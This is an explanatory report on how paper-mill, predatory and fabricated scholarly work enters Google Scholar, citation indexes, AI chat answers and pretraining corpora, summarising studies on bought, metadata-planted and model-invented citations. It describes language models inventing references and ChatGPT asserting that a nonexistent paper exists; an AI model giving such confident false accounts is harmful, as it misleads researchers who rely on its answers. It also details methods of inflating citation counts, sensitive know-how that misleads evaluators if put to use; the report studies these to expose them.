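Google Scholar has the lowest barrier to inclusion. It uses automated crawlers and mainly technical criteria, so anyone can upload a suitably formatted paper for it to find. Its search page has no option to limit results to peer-reviewed work. A predatory journal, or one that copies another journal's title, therefore needs only a website that the crawlers can read.

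OpenAlex, a free catalogue that many research tools build on, combines records from Crossref, institutional repositories and several other sources. A publisher that registers its DOIs with Crossref can get its articles into OpenAlex without applying, and Crossref does not examine its members' peer review.

Scopus and Web of Science, the two main commercial indexes, assess journals that apply to join and can later remove them. This is a real obstacle for a new predatory journal, but a paper mill can avoid it by placing its papers in journals that are already indexed. Removal also comes late. Scopus has since dropped 13 of the 39 ARDA journals it listed in 2020, compared with 147 of the 27,197 active journals it covered overall. Its assessors therefore found problems with a third of these suspect journals, but only after the journals had published papers while listed in Scopus. Some indexes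 keep a journal's articles even after removing the journal.

PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers, accepts both whole journals and individual manuscripts from authors. The US National Institutes of Health requires the researchers it funds to deposit their accepted papers there, whichever journal accepted them. PubMed, the best-known medical search engine, lists those papers alongside articles from journals that passed the stricter selection for MEDLINE, its curated core. Grudniewicz and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that funders such as the NIH ultimately pay millions of dollars in fees to predatory publishers, so some of the resulting papers will qualify for deposit.

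Richardson and colleagues' data give rough rates for four indexes.

| Index | What it contained | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | 29,956 of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles (91 per cent) | Experts' lists of suspect papers, merged for the 2025 study |
| Scopus | 106 of 188 journals (56 per cent) | All journals that ARDA listed from January 2018 to March 2024 |
| Web of Science | 51 of 188 journals (27 per cent) | The same journals |
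| MEDLINE | 2 of 188 journals (1 per cent) | The same journals |

The MEDLINE figure is low partly because ARDA's journals also cover fields such as law and archaeology, which a medical index would leave out anyway. The OpenAlex figure may be too high for mill papers as a whole, because experts are more likely to examine papers that are easy to find.

These rates show how many suspect papers or journals an index contains, not what share of the index is suspect. Nobody knows that share, though it matters more to somebody running a search. The 29,956 suspect articles in OpenAlex come from many years, yet they equal only about half of one per cent of the 5.6 million articles it records for 2020 alone. But most mill papers have probably not been detected. The New York Times (2025) reported that the team behind the PNAS study used a statistical model of how suspicious papers are discovered to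 estimate that the true number may be 100 times greater, or more than three million papers.

An average would also hide large differences between subjects. Richardson and colleagues compared neighbouring fields of RNA biology and found that retractions peaked at around 4 per cent of papers on microRNAs and cancer, against about 0.1 per cent for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Journals corrected papers at similar rates in all the fields, which suggests that readers scrutinised each field about equally. A chatbot searching for microRNAs and cancer is therefore probably drawing on a much worse literature than one searching for gene editing.

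### ChatGPT's phrases in Google Scholar

Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, made an early attempt to measure machine-written papers in an index. They searched for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They read the 227 resulting papers together and set aside 88 that had used the software legitimately or declared its use, for instance by quoting a chatbot as an object of study. The other 139 had used ChatGPT without declaring it or in an apparently deceptive way.

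Of these 139 papers, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes and 19 were in indexed journals. Another 19 were student papers in university databases, and 12 were working papers, mostly on preprint servers. Thirty-two papers were about computing, 27 about the environment and 20 about health. Haider and colleagues point out that these three subjects, which make up 57 per cent of the papers, are all relevant to public policy and could attract people who want to influence it.

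The researchers then searched Google for the exact titles of the health and environment papers. They found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses on 20 sites, and the 27 environment papers at 56 addresses on 26 sites. ResearchGate was the most common host for both. The researchers did not search pirate libraries, which may hold more copies. If a journal retracts one of these papers, the copies may stay online without a notice.

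The study shows that such papers get into Google Scholar and spread, but it can't show how common they are, because it could find only papers whose authors had carelessly left a chatbot's apology in the text, and it had no count of all the papers searched. The word "fabricated" in the title also claims more than the study tested. The researchers judged how authors had used ChatGPT, not whether the findings were false, and an author with real data might have used it to write the introduction.

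Later studies cover far more papers, but traces of AI have become less useful for detecting fraud as they have become more common. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT*, tracked 12 words that language models favour across six databases. Forms of "underscore" appeared in about 20 per cent of open-access papers in PubMed Central in 2024, up from 3.6 per cent in 2022. Kousha and Thelwall stress that such counts can't separate text a model wrote from text it edited, and they welcome the help that models give to authors who are not native speakers of English. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of new biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance by late 2025.

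References to works that don't exist are better evidence of careless or dishonest writing. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers an analysis by Topaz and colleagues. They also found that one publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals in their data. The one in 277 figure is a share of the indexed papers themselves, unlike the rates in the table. But it measures only one fault, and an honest author may have relied on a chatbot for the bibliography.

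### How fast paper-mill output is growing

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles published each year doubles every 1.5 years. The scientific literature as a whole takes 15 years to double. At those rates, mill output would grow tenfold in five years while the literature grew by about a quarter.

This estimate comes from merged lists that experts had compiled, typically by searching for unexpected similarities between papers in different journals. For comparison, the number of retracted articles doubled every 3.3 years, based on 47,387 retraction records. The number of articles with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, doubled every 3.6 years, based on 105,325 articles.

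The main weakness is that all the data on fraud, including retractions and PubPeer comments, depend on somebody having looked for it. Detected fraud could rise much faster than actual fraud if there are more investigators, if they have better tools, or if they have concentrated on recent papers. Richardson and colleagues admit that organised fraud may always have been extensive and has only now come to light. The projections also start from 2020, before ChatGPT, so they don't show how AI text generation has affected the trade.

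Richardson (2025) writes in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* that paper mills still have no standard definition and that working out the exact size of the problem is "nigh-impossible". The 1.5-year figure is best read as a measure of how fast known cases are growing.

The finding that correction lags behind is firmer. Journals had retracted only 8,589 of the 29,956 suspected mill papers in OpenAlex, or 28.7 per cent. Richardson and colleagues expect that only about a quarter of such papers will ever be retracted, and that about a tenth will end up in a journal that an index has dropped. An AI system that excluded every retracted paper would still include most of the suspected mill papers.

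### Predatory and paper-mill articles in AI answers

Few studies have directly counted predatory or paper-mill articles in AI answers. Most studies of AI citations check only whether the cited work exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and checked 40,529 of them against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. A paper-mill article with an ordinary catalogue record would pass that check. For *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026), Ettien, Downing and colleagues had librarians test six chat tools in 2024 and look up each citation by hand, but judging the quality of the articles was outside the project's scope.

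Tests with retracted papers come closest to directly counting how often unvetted papers reach AI answers. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. For each article, Hammer gave the tools its keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and relevant papers. Microsoft Copilot presented the retracted article without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases, ChatGPT 5 in 3, and Claude and Perplexity in 6 each. Among the tools made for research, Consensus and ScienceOS did so in 6 cases each and SciSpace in 8.

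These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, because the keywords described the retracted article and most of the articles were famous. But retracted papers are also easier to catch than undetected mill papers, because a tool could look up their public retraction notices. Many retracted papers also have nothing to do with mills or predatory journals.

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) examined the references given by Asta, an Allen Institute for AI tool that searches Semantic Scholar and writes literature reports. Ten questions about research evaluation, each asked twice a few days apart, produced 262 references the first time and 273 the second. The study recorded the journals and citation counts, and found that 28 of the first 262 works had not yet been cited, but it did not assess whether any of the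 journals were predatory. The Allen Institute also publishes a list of the works Asta cites for its users, which covered about 2.1 million publications by October 2025. Matching that list against the 32,786 suspected mill papers would give a first count of how many Asta has cited, without new queries.

A fuller study would have to label individual articles as well as journals, since paper mills publish in ordinary journals. It would also have to define "predatory" before looking at any answers. The sample would need to be large, because if one cited paper in 200 came from a mill, 262 references would contain only one or two, too few to compare tools. Each question would need several runs because Asta's references changed so much between rounds. For one question, only 13 of the original 38 references appeared again. Some citations would need tracing by hand, as 23 of the first 262 were listed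 without a journal or other source.

The same questions should go to PubMed and Google Scholar, to show whether AI tools make the problem worse or only repeat what any search would find. AI tools may even do better on well-studied topics. Library guidance from UW Oshkosh summarises a 2026 study in which AI search tools and traditional databases both tended to favour highly cited papers and high-impact journals. That preference would help little with the migraine powder, because the only papers on it are the owner's and those that cite them.

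Predatory articles can also reach an AI answer through sound articles that cite them. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* followed 25 predatory journals and found that their output fell after 2016, while the number of articles citing them rose steadily from 2014 to 2022. Asta may cite papers mentioned in the passages it quotes, as well as the papers it retrieves. If it quotes a passage from a respectable review that cites a predatory article, its report could therefore cite that article even though its search never found it.

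## Bought, planted and invented citations

An article gains some standing whenever a respectable author cites it, and people with no time to read a paper often go by its citation count. The count has some value as a sign of trust because each citation should reflect a separate decision by another researcher, who found the work, judged it relevant and cited it under their own name. One author cannot easily persuade hundreds of strangers to do that.

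Researchers are supposed to read a work before deciding to cite it, but often they don't. The librarian Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, mentions a 2003 estimate that only about 20 per cent of citing authors had read the original paper, while the rest probably copied the reference from someone else's list. The blog post *on citations ai and not reading* (2025) attributes unread citations to the habit of using references as a signal, which it describes as a deeper problem than AI.

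*Features and signals in precocious citation impact* lists several of the many ways to raise a citation count without genuine readers. Some authors cite themselves excessively. Members of citation cartels cite each other's papers without good reason, and dishonest editors accept papers that no reviewer has properly examined. An author can also buy citations, a publisher can add them to a paper's DOI metadata without changing the paper itself, and a language model can produce a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

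### The invented cyclist

Google Scholar counts citations in the reference lists of documents its crawlers find. In 2011 Google added public profiles, which show a researcher's total citations and h-index. The h-index is the largest number h for which the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012), in *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, set out to inflate these numbers in the crudest way they could think of.

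Members of a research group made up a researcher called Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador, named after two cyclists who had faced doping allegations. In less than half a day, they wrote a short text, padded it with material from the group's website, ran it through Google Translate and divided it into six documents. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, for a total of 774 citations. They put the documents on a University of Granada web page on 17 April 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them on 12 May.

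The experiment raised Robinson-García's citations from 4 to 29 and h-index from 1 to 4. Delgado López-Cózar's citations rose from 862 to 1,297, but the h-index rose only from 15 to 17, because most of the new citations went to papers that still had too few to count towards it. The group also calculated how the experiment would have changed Google's journal rankings if Google had updated them at the time. One journal in which they often published would have climbed from 20th to 5th among Spanish-language titles.

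The researchers deleted the documents on 17 May, but when they published their account on 29 May, Google Scholar still showed the records and counted the citations. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) reports that two days after publication, Google erased Pantani-Contador and took down the three researchers' profiles for some weeks without telling them. But it left up a seventh document, which Robinson-García had uploaded in January as a trial. That document cited 36 papers by Torres-Salinas, and the published account had not mentioned it. Google did not remove it until weeks after restoring the profiles, which is good evidence that Google was reacting to the account and had not detected the fraud itself.

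### Fifty citations for 300 dollars

About eleven years later, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) at New York University Abu Dhabi repeated the trick with machine-written papers and then bought more citations, as they report in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*. They first emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten of the world's top-ranked universities to ask whether they relied on citation counts, and got 574 responses. Most of those who had evaluated other scientists said they considered the counts, and over 60 per cent of these took them mainly from Google Scholar. With a response rate below 2 per cent, the exact shares are unreliable, but Google Scholar's lead over every other source was large.

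The group then invented an author at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news under that name. The articles cited only each other, so that no real researcher would benefit. The group tried to upload the articles to four servers, with differing results.

| Server | Opening an account | Uploading the articles | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Needed an address at a credible institution or another user's endorsement, so the group got no account | – | – |
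| Authorea | No check | Accepted after two days | Deleted the account and all its articles |
| OSF | No check | Accepted after two days | Left them online |
| ResearchGate | Asked for proof of research activity but apparently did not verify it | Accepted at once | Left them online |

Google Scholar found the articles and credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which made this nonexistent person its 36th most cited researcher in the field of "Fake News". Some of the reference lists named papers that the group had never written. Google Scholar listed those too and added their citations to the total.

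Google Scholar kept counting the citations from Authorea after Authorea had deleted the articles. Somebody could therefore upload a batch of papers, wait for Google Scholar to index them and then delete them to hide the evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that this may already be happening. They picked out five real authors with highly irregular profiles and found that 32 per cent of the papers citing them had disappeared from their host servers. Moderators may have deleted some of these papers, though, and the group could not tell who had deleted each one.

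One of these five profiles led them to a business that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". Posing as their invented author, they contacted the seller on WhatsApp, who charged 300 dollars for 50 citations or 500 dollars for 100. They bought 50 and sent the seller ten of the ChatGPT articles. Within 40 days the citations had appeared in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. In each of the five papers, at least 69 per cent of the listed references were not cited in the text, and two papers cited none of their references. Other customers seem to have bought citations in the same papers, since one outside author received 23 identical citations from three of them.

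A single purchase proves that citations are for sale but doesn't show how many people buy them. Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking for likely buyers by measuring how concentrated a researcher's citations are. Their c²-index is the largest number n for which n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. In a database of more than 200 million papers, 99 per cent of scientists with at least 100 citations had an index of 12 or less. Some Nobel laureates exceeded 40, because other scientists often cite many of their papers together, but these bulk citations made up only a small part of their totals. A high index is therefore suspicious mainly when bulk citations also make up a large share of the researcher's total. Even then it can't prove a purchase, because reference lists don't record payments.

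Google Scholar indexed the ChatGPT articles in 2023 as easily as it had indexed Pantani-Contador's documents in 2012. At least one weakness remained in late 2025, when Tay described how Google Scholar still created entries for works it had found only in reference lists.

### References that exist only in metadata

The seller's five papers had padded reference lists, so anyone who opened them could see that the references had nothing to do with the text. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that readers can't see in the paper, in which the publisher adds extra references only to the metadata it sends to Crossref. This works because Crossref passes on publishers' reference lists as received, and services such as Dimensions, a commercial research database, count the citations in them.

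The researchers noticed the problem through an article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads after less than two months online. Most of the citations came from three journals of one Indian publisher, but when the researchers opened the citing papers, they didn't find the article in any of the reference lists. Google Scholar showed no citations for the article, probably because it reads the documents themselves, whereas databases that rely on Crossref are exposed to fake metadata. Google Scholar is still vulnerable to fake papers.

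The researchers compared the number of references listed on the publisher's website and at Crossref for 3,506 articles in the three journals. The Crossref list was longer for 230 of them. The 5,978 extra references made up about 9 per cent of all the references the journals had registered. One article had seven references on its web page and 47 at Crossref. One scholar gained 3,103 citations from the extra references and another gained 1,564.

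Besançon and colleagues call 5,978 a lower bound, because genuine references missing from a record can offset an equal number of false ones. But the total also includes honest mistakes. One publication's record lists its 150 references twice and another's lists its 27 references four times, which together account for 231 of the extra entries.

A much larger case came to light in July 2024, when a reader noticed a three-month-old article with 237 citations in the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. For *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025), Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues compared the references in the journal's PDFs with those in its Crossref records. One method located the last genuine reference in the PDF and treated whatever followed it in the Crossref record as planted. Another searched the full text of the PDF for each registered reference.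 The first found 80,205 planted references and the second 80,909, so the choice of method made little difference.

All the planted references cited the journal itself. In March 2024, the first affected records had one each, but by October some had 71. A single article received 6,059 of them. OpenAlex and Dimensions didn't count them all, but still credited the article with about 1,800 and 1,700 citations respectively. The researchers saw no reason to think that the article's authors were responsible. Crossref asked the publisher for an explanation in November 2024, concluded from the replies that the publisher had intended to manipulate the record, and began to revoke its membership.

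Nobody knows how common the practice is. Besançon and colleagues tried to compare the lengths of reference lists for 47 million documents, and in more than four million the Crossref list was noticeably longer than the one their software extracted from the PDF. They do not treat these as fraud, because the software often misses references and some papers keep part of their list in a supplementary file.

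### 111 million references

Before 2022, invented references mostly came from human error. But language models produce them easily, because they can assemble a plausible author, title and journal without looking anything up. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all of them invented references, at rates from 14 to 95 per cent.

Authors, moderators and editors can remove invented references before a paper is finished, so these rates don't show how many survive. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many do, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers were preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), and a 10 per cent sample of recent articles in PubMed Central.

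They first looked up every title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1 per cent of the references. They then used a language model to help set aside references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and repair titles that the software had misread. That left 1.54 per cent unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

Some real works still didn't turn up in any search, because they were obscure or the software had garbled their titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't call any individual reference invented. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the normal error rate and counted only the excess after that. Checking by hand gives more certainty about each case but is slow. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education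 papers and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were fabricated.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent in arXiv and 1.91 per cent in SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. SSRN had the highest rate, but PubMed Central, whose articles are mostly peer reviewed, supplied nearly two thirds of the August total because of its size.

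The estimate is probably too low. It covers only invented titles, so it misses real papers cited for claims they don't make, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common. It could also miss invented titles that have spread from paper to paper, because in the last step they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it.

Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a check of 136,471 articles that began by looking up whether each reference's DOI existed in Crossref, without comparing it with the rest of the reference. An invented title with another paper's DOI would pass this check. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a Columbia University team avoided this problem in an audit of 126 million biomedical references by comparing the record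 behind each identifier with the details given in the citing paper.

Zhao and colleagues found the invented references spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half their references unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Invented references were most common in the social sciences and computer science, in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models, and in papers by small teams. Authors who cited nonexistent work had published much less before 2023 than comparable authors had. This pattern would fit inexperienced researchers accepting a model's suggestions, most of them real, without looking up each one.

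Moderators and journals caught few of these references. The group, which includes arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. Invented references were several times more common in the rejected manuscripts than in accepted papers, although moderators don't systematically check reference lists. But the group estimates that 78.8 per cent of invented references got past moderation. The group also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Rates were lower in the highest-impact journals and higher in the lowest-impact ones, but didn't vary consistently with impact among the many journals in between.

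Journal editors can also mistakenly cite fake references in their own writing. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports on an editorial that attributed papers to two real academics, both of whom said they had never written them.

### Telling carelessness from fraud

Bought and planted citations always benefit someone, whereas an author who lets a model invent a reference usually gains only a longer bibliography. This is the most useful difference for telling invented citations from the other two kinds.

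| Kind of citation | Where it appears | Typical pattern | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | In the reference list, often with no mention in the text | The same block of works in several unrelated papers | The customer |
| Planted in metadata | Only in the DOI record | Extra entries after the genuine ones | A few authors, or the publisher's own journal |
| Invented by a language model | In the reference list and often in the text | One or two among many real references | Usually nobody, sometimes a well-known researcher |

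The pattern alone can make a mistake look like manipulation, or the reverse. Besançon and colleagues found a journal of laser dentistry whose records all contained exactly 155 references. Each record began with the article's own list and continued with the same unrelated works. This looked like large-scale planting, but most likely somebody kept pasting new lists over the start of an old one without deleting the rest. The researchers wrote that even the data on the 80,205 references could not clearly separate manipulation from a malfunction. The publisher's replies, rather than the data alone, persuaded Crossref.

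An invented reference can also be deliberate. Ibrahim and colleagues raised their fictional author's citation count with papers they had made up for the purpose, and a real author could do the same. A series of nonexistent works that all credit one person would suggest this. A stray reference to a famous name is much more likely to be a mistake. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Cabanac, who helped to uncover the planted references, was himself credited with a nonexistent paper. Google Scholar notified him that a dental journal had cited it, and its title resembled that of one of his preprints.

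Intent matters less to someone who relies on citation counts, because a careless reference raises the count as much as a purchased one does.

### A paper that nobody wrote

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who edits a journal, received a manuscript that cited a 2021 article by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". Williamson had never written it, though the topic and the named journal were plausible. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) recalls searching for the title online and finding it again with a different year, a different journal and a second author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom Williamson had written other work.

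The paper had its own entry in Google Scholar, with 43 citations. Tay explains that Google Scholar extracts the references from each document it collects and tries to match each one to a work it already has. If it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "CITATION" and usually without a link to any text. This is useful for old books and other works that exist only in print. But because Google Scholar has no document to check, a work that doesn't exist can get an entry too, and further papers that cite it raise its count. Tay suspects that several papers must cite a work before Google Scholar lists it.

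The entry then makes the reference look valid to the next author who checks it. Some journal platforms also attach a library link to every reference. A reader who follows one can find an ordinary-looking catalogue record with an offer to order the paper from another library.

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as fake because it found a social media post about it, but the answer changed with the wording of the question. *GhostCite* also found that language models judged an average of 38 per cent of references correctly, which is worse than guessing.

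A language model may not have started this chain. Tay found papers citing the reference that were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though they came from such poor sources that the dates may be wrong. The different versions of the reference do look like a model's work, according to *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, Digital Humanities Now's summary of a study of this reference. The study concluded that models recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways, so different users can get nearly the same citation to a nonexistent paper.

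People also cited nonexistent works without AI. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) follows a made-up reference that served only to illustrate the publisher Elsevier's preferred citation format. More than 500 works had cited it by 2019, presumably because authors forgot to delete it from a template or copied it from one another. Zhao and colleagues found that such cases, in which a paper cites an untraceable work that already appears in Google Scholar as a citation, have increased steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections.

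### Whether models prefer well-known work

If language models tend to recommend highly cited work, an inflated citation count might also make them more likely to recommend a paper. *GhostCite* gives some direct evidence of such a preference. When the researchers repeated their requests, the models kept citing famous computer science papers, while references to less prominent work were more likely to be invented. The share of invented references also rose from 28 per cent for works dated 2000 to 99 per cent for works dated 2025. Models evidently reproduce references to works that many later texts have mentioned and invent the others.

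Zhao and colleagues found a similar tilt in published papers. Real researchers named in invented arXiv references had on average 58.3 per cent more citations and 68.8 per cent more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers, which suggests that models influence those references too. But people chose the final lists, and inexperienced authors might cite famous names more often even without a model's help. The comparison matched papers by date, subject and length of reference list, but it cannot rule out that explanation.

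Neither study shows that a model responds to the citation count itself. A model without a search tool has learned from texts that mention some works more often than others; it doesn't look up citation counts. The 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought raised the count on a Google Scholar profile, but they came from only five papers, which would add very little to the text a model learns from.

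## How scholarly documents enter pretraining corpora

A language model can learn from the migraine paper only if a developer's software finds the file, extracts its text and keeps it through several rounds of filtering. Most commercial developers don't disclose these steps, but some research groups do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), one of the fullest accounts, describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models' main training corpus contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ordinary web pages supply 76 per cent of them, PDFs from an academic crawl almost 14 per cent, and arXiv papers just under 1 per cent.

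Ettinger and colleagues describe how they gathered and filtered the PDFs, but they don't mention checking which journal published a paper, whether anyone reviewed it or whether a journal has retracted it.

### Collecting the papers

The Allen Institute ran its own crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. The crawler followed site owners' instructions and did not bypass paywalls. By December 2024 it had collected 238 million different PDFs. The choice of starting sites is the closest this pipeline comes to judging sources, and it makes no distinction between repository uploads and journal articles. The paywall rule probably skews the collection towards free material, including preprints, self-deposited papers and articles in predatory journals. An article from a subscription journal gets in only if somebody has posted a free copy.

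Other builders start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that anyone can download. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made entirely from PDFs in this archive. The corpus contains 475 million documents and about 3 trillion tokens. Many of the English files come from general storage services run by companies such as Amazon, Google and GoDaddy, so the web address often doesn't reveal who published a document. The most common sources also include arXiv, the open-access publisher MDPI and a website with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

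Common Crawl used to store only the first megabyte of each file, which cut off many PDFs. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) examined 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl and found that the limit had truncated 23 per cent of the documents, which held 63 per cent of the text. Two common extraction programs recovered only 1.4 and 11.4 per cent of the text in the truncated files. Common Crawl raised the limit to five megabytes in 2025, but documents holding 30 per cent of the text would still have been truncated under the new limit.

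Hugging Face tried to download 303 million truncated files again and got 137 million usable ones. A corpus builder who skips the second download loses most long theses and illustrated reports but keeps short papers with few images, which are also the easiest to fabricate.

The German academic web corpus uses a narrower set of sources. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built from 26 crawls of the websites of German institutions that can award doctorates, starting from about 150 web domains. The corpus has 122 million documents and 314 billion tokens. An outsider can't easily post a paper on a university's own website, and the people who ran the crawls dropped repositories during the process. But the corpus contains staff profiles, news and administrative documents as well as research, and Idahl and colleagues warn that inclusion does not certify a document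 as suitable for training.

A builder can also download an existing collection in bulk. This is the one stage at which a paper's venue is often known, because collections such as PubMed Central record the journal. In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) took papers from the scholarly collections PubMed Central, arXiv and S2ORC. Where the metadata gave a document's type, they used it to separate books from papers and processed the two differently. They describe no filter based on the journal.

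Developers were already choosing scholarly sources in 2022, when Meta trained a science model on a corpus that included 48 million papers and that *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) calls "highly curated". The corpus had 106 billion tokens, about an eighth of what the PDFs alone contribute to Olmo 3, and curation becomes harder as corpora grow.

### Turning PDFs into text

A PDF stores drawing instructions, such as where to place each letter, but often doesn't record which column a line belongs to or the reading order, so extraction software has to work these out. One method reads the stored letters and infers the layout, which takes little compute. Another uses a model to transcribe an image of each page, which takes more compute but handles complicated pages better. Hugging Face trained a small classifier to choose between the two methods and sent 369 million of its 1.29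 billion files to the transcription model.

Both methods can produce text that was never in the document. The one that needs less computing power may join words from neighbouring columns. Hugging Face's transcription model sometimes wrote fluent paragraphs for pages that were blank or had only a picture. This affected about 0.1 per cent of pages. The invented passages always began with "The", so the team could find the suspect pages, check them with another model and delete the invented text.

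Cleaning the text can also remove signs of where a paper came from. To remove headers, footers, watermarks and company names, Hugging Face compared the lines at the top and bottom of each page and deleted patterns that recurred on enough pages. Journals often print their title and the DOI in those lines. The biology server bioRxiv uses the same space to say that a preprint has not been certified by peer review, so this rule could delete that notice from the training text.

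### Language, duplicates and personal information

The Allen Institute's filters removed more than half of its PDFs.

| Step | What the software removed | PDFs left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | – | 238 million |
| Language, spam and extraction | Text in other languages, files with too many spam or search-marketing words, files that the transcription model failed to read | 160 million |
| Deduplication | Near-copies of other files | 156 million |
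| Personal information | Private documents such as bank statements | 148 million |
| Simple rules | Remaining foreign-language files, and files with more than 30 per cent tables or 20 per cent numbers | 108 million |

Deduplication software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words. It then estimates the similarity of two documents, which is the number of distinct runs found in both divided by the number found in either. Ettinger and colleagues aimed to catch pairs of PDFs with a similarity of at least 75 per cent. Deduplication limits what someone can gain by posting copies of a paper. The fabricated-looking health papers that Haider and colleagues found at 46 web addresses would mostly be reduced to one copy each. Reworded versions would survive, and so would a batch like the 1,655 Zenodo papers if each had its own text.

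Of these steps, only the search for personal information uses a model to classify documents by type of publication. A language model checks the first page for sensitive details, and a smaller one uses the first 5,000 characters to identify the document type. The filter keeps types meant for the public, which include research papers, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

### What a quality score measures

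A quality classifier is a small model that gives each document d a score s(d). The builder picks a threshold t and keeps the document if

s(d) ≥ t

Raising the threshold t makes the corpus smaller and closer to the kind of text the classifier was designed to favour. Builders often set t by rank instead of a fixed score, for example by keeping the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents.

For web pages, Ettinger and colleagues used a classifier called fastText. It turns each word into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the document, giving a single list x(d). The score is then

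s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x(d) + b))

where the training process chooses the weights w and the constant b so that good examples score near 1 and bad ones near 0. The only input is the words on the page. A journal's name could affect the score as a word like any other, but the classifier has no way to look up whether the journal exists.

The good examples came from four collections. ELI5 contains answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat-200k and WildChat-1M consist mainly of instructions and conversations with answers written by language models. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. A high score therefore means a page reads like a helpful explanation. It may also mean the page reads like a chatbot's answer, in which case the scoring would favour machine-written text, but showing this would take a separate test.

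Hugging Face instead wrote scoring instructions and had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, apply them to about 300,000 samples. It then trained a smaller model to predict the scores. The smaller model scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If the document was longer than 10,000 characters, it also scored the last 2,048 tokens and used the higher score. It could therefore score a long paper without reading the methods section.

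The company tried several sets of instructions with different ideas of quality:

| Instructions | What scores well | How Hugging Face used them |
|---|---|---|
| EDU | Clear teaching material for school pupils, without advanced content | To select the top 10 per cent for a separate education corpus |
| EDU-V2 | Academic articles (4 out of 5) and advanced research (5 out of 5) | Tested but not adopted |
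| DCLM | Question-and-answer text and step-by-step instructions, with research papers at 3 out of 5 | To remove spam scoring below 1 from the English files |

Suppose a builder used the EDU-V2 instructions with a threshold of 3.5, one of the settings Hugging Face tested. The scores in this example are made up for illustration. The false migraine paper has an abstract, a methods section, a table of results and a cautious discussion, so it scores 4 and stays. A small clinic's web page correctly says that nobody has properly tested the powder, but it consists of three misspelled sentences between the opening hours and a phone number, so it scores 1 and the builder discards it. Both scores follow the instructions, which cover depth, context and explanation but not whether a trial took place.

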